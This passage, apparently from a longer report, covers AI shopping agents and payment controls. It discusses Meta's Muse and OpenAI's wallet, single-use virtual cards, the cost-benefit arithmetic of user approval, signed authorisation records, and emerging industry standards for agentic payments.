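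Even a team of agents with one owner benefits from some structure in its messages. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. If the assistant passes the request on as a sentence, the booking agent may assume the traveller is an executive and book business class from the wrong city. If the assistant sends a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops to ask. The assistant can still use a language model to find out when the conference takes place.

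The plan is worth checking separately. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few of the mistakes passed to them.

### Agents that shop for people

Personal shopping agents combine a language model's flexibility with strict control over payment. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's October earnings call, as Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*, relays it, shopping was the most common use and purchases averaged more than $200. Stripe, whose wallet Link handles some of the payments for American users, describes roughly this sequence:

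1. The user connects a Link account to Muse and asks for something, such as a pair of shoes.
2. Muse finds the shoes and asks the user to approve the total.
3. If the shop accepts Link, the wallet pays with the user's preferred method. Otherwise it issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

Muse never sees the card details, so a dishonest seller can't talk it into revealing them. OpenAI introduced a similar wallet for its personal agents, called Dots, on 13 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check and that the wallet would be available first to Pro subscribers in the United States.

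These controls limit what an agent can spend, but they don't ensure that it chooses well. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) notes that an agent can order the wrong shoe size at the correct price. The user has to catch that mistake when approving the order.

Approval is worthwhile when it saves the user more, on average, than the time spent checking is worth. As a rough example, suppose an agent gets one purchase in 50 wrong, the user would spot every mistake, and checking takes half a minute, which the user values at 17 cents. If a mistake on a $200 order costs $30 in postage and wasted time, checking saves an average of 60 cents. If the order is for a $3 item and a mistake would lose the user the full $3, checking saves only 6 cents, less than the user's time is worth. Users will probably want to drop approval for small purchases first.

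Axios reported in June that a deal between Visa and OpenAI would let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can use and decide which purchases need approval (*Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026). Steele (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time (*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

### Proving what the owner agreed to

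When agents buy things without users approving each purchase, a shop needs another way to know that an order is genuine. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards group, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents should carry cryptographic proof of what a person authorised and within what limits.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google released in September 2025, uses signed records to show what a user has authorized an agent to buy. If the user is present, the shop signs a record of the goods and the price, and the user signs to approve it. If the user will be away, they sign their limits in advance, such as "running shoes, size 42, under 120 euros, by Friday". Any later change to the record invalidates the signature. These records are close to the public commitments that Munindar Singh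 proposed. But a program can check a price limit much more easily than it can decide whether shoes are "comfortable".

By late 2026 the industry had several overlapping efforts and no single standard:

- In August, Visa, Mastercard, the payments firm Rain and about two dozen others formed an alliance to standardise authorisation and risk management, according to Adams (2026), in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*.
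- EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for payment cards, released a draft framework for comment. It would let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer had authorised the agent to do, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains.
- In October, Meta, Sierra, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others were developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

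*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) predicts that shops will support several protocols together instead of waiting for one to become the standard. That seems likely, because identifying an agent, describing an order and transferring money are separate tasks. A general protocol such as A2A can carry messages between agents, but the shop still needs a payment protocol to get paid.

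A standard also can't force a shop to deal with agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Shopify opened its checkout to Muse while Amazon blocked Muse from its site. And much of today's agent shopping involves only one agent, because Muse often works through a retailer's ordinary website.

EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce* describes Mastercard's plans for a separate system for frequent, very small payments between agents. If an agent buys pieces of data for half a cent each, nobody can approve every purchase. A daily cap of $20 would allow 4,000 purchases and limit the owner's loss to $20 a day, however persuasive the sellers are. The owner would have to check a sample of the data to find out whether it was worth buying.
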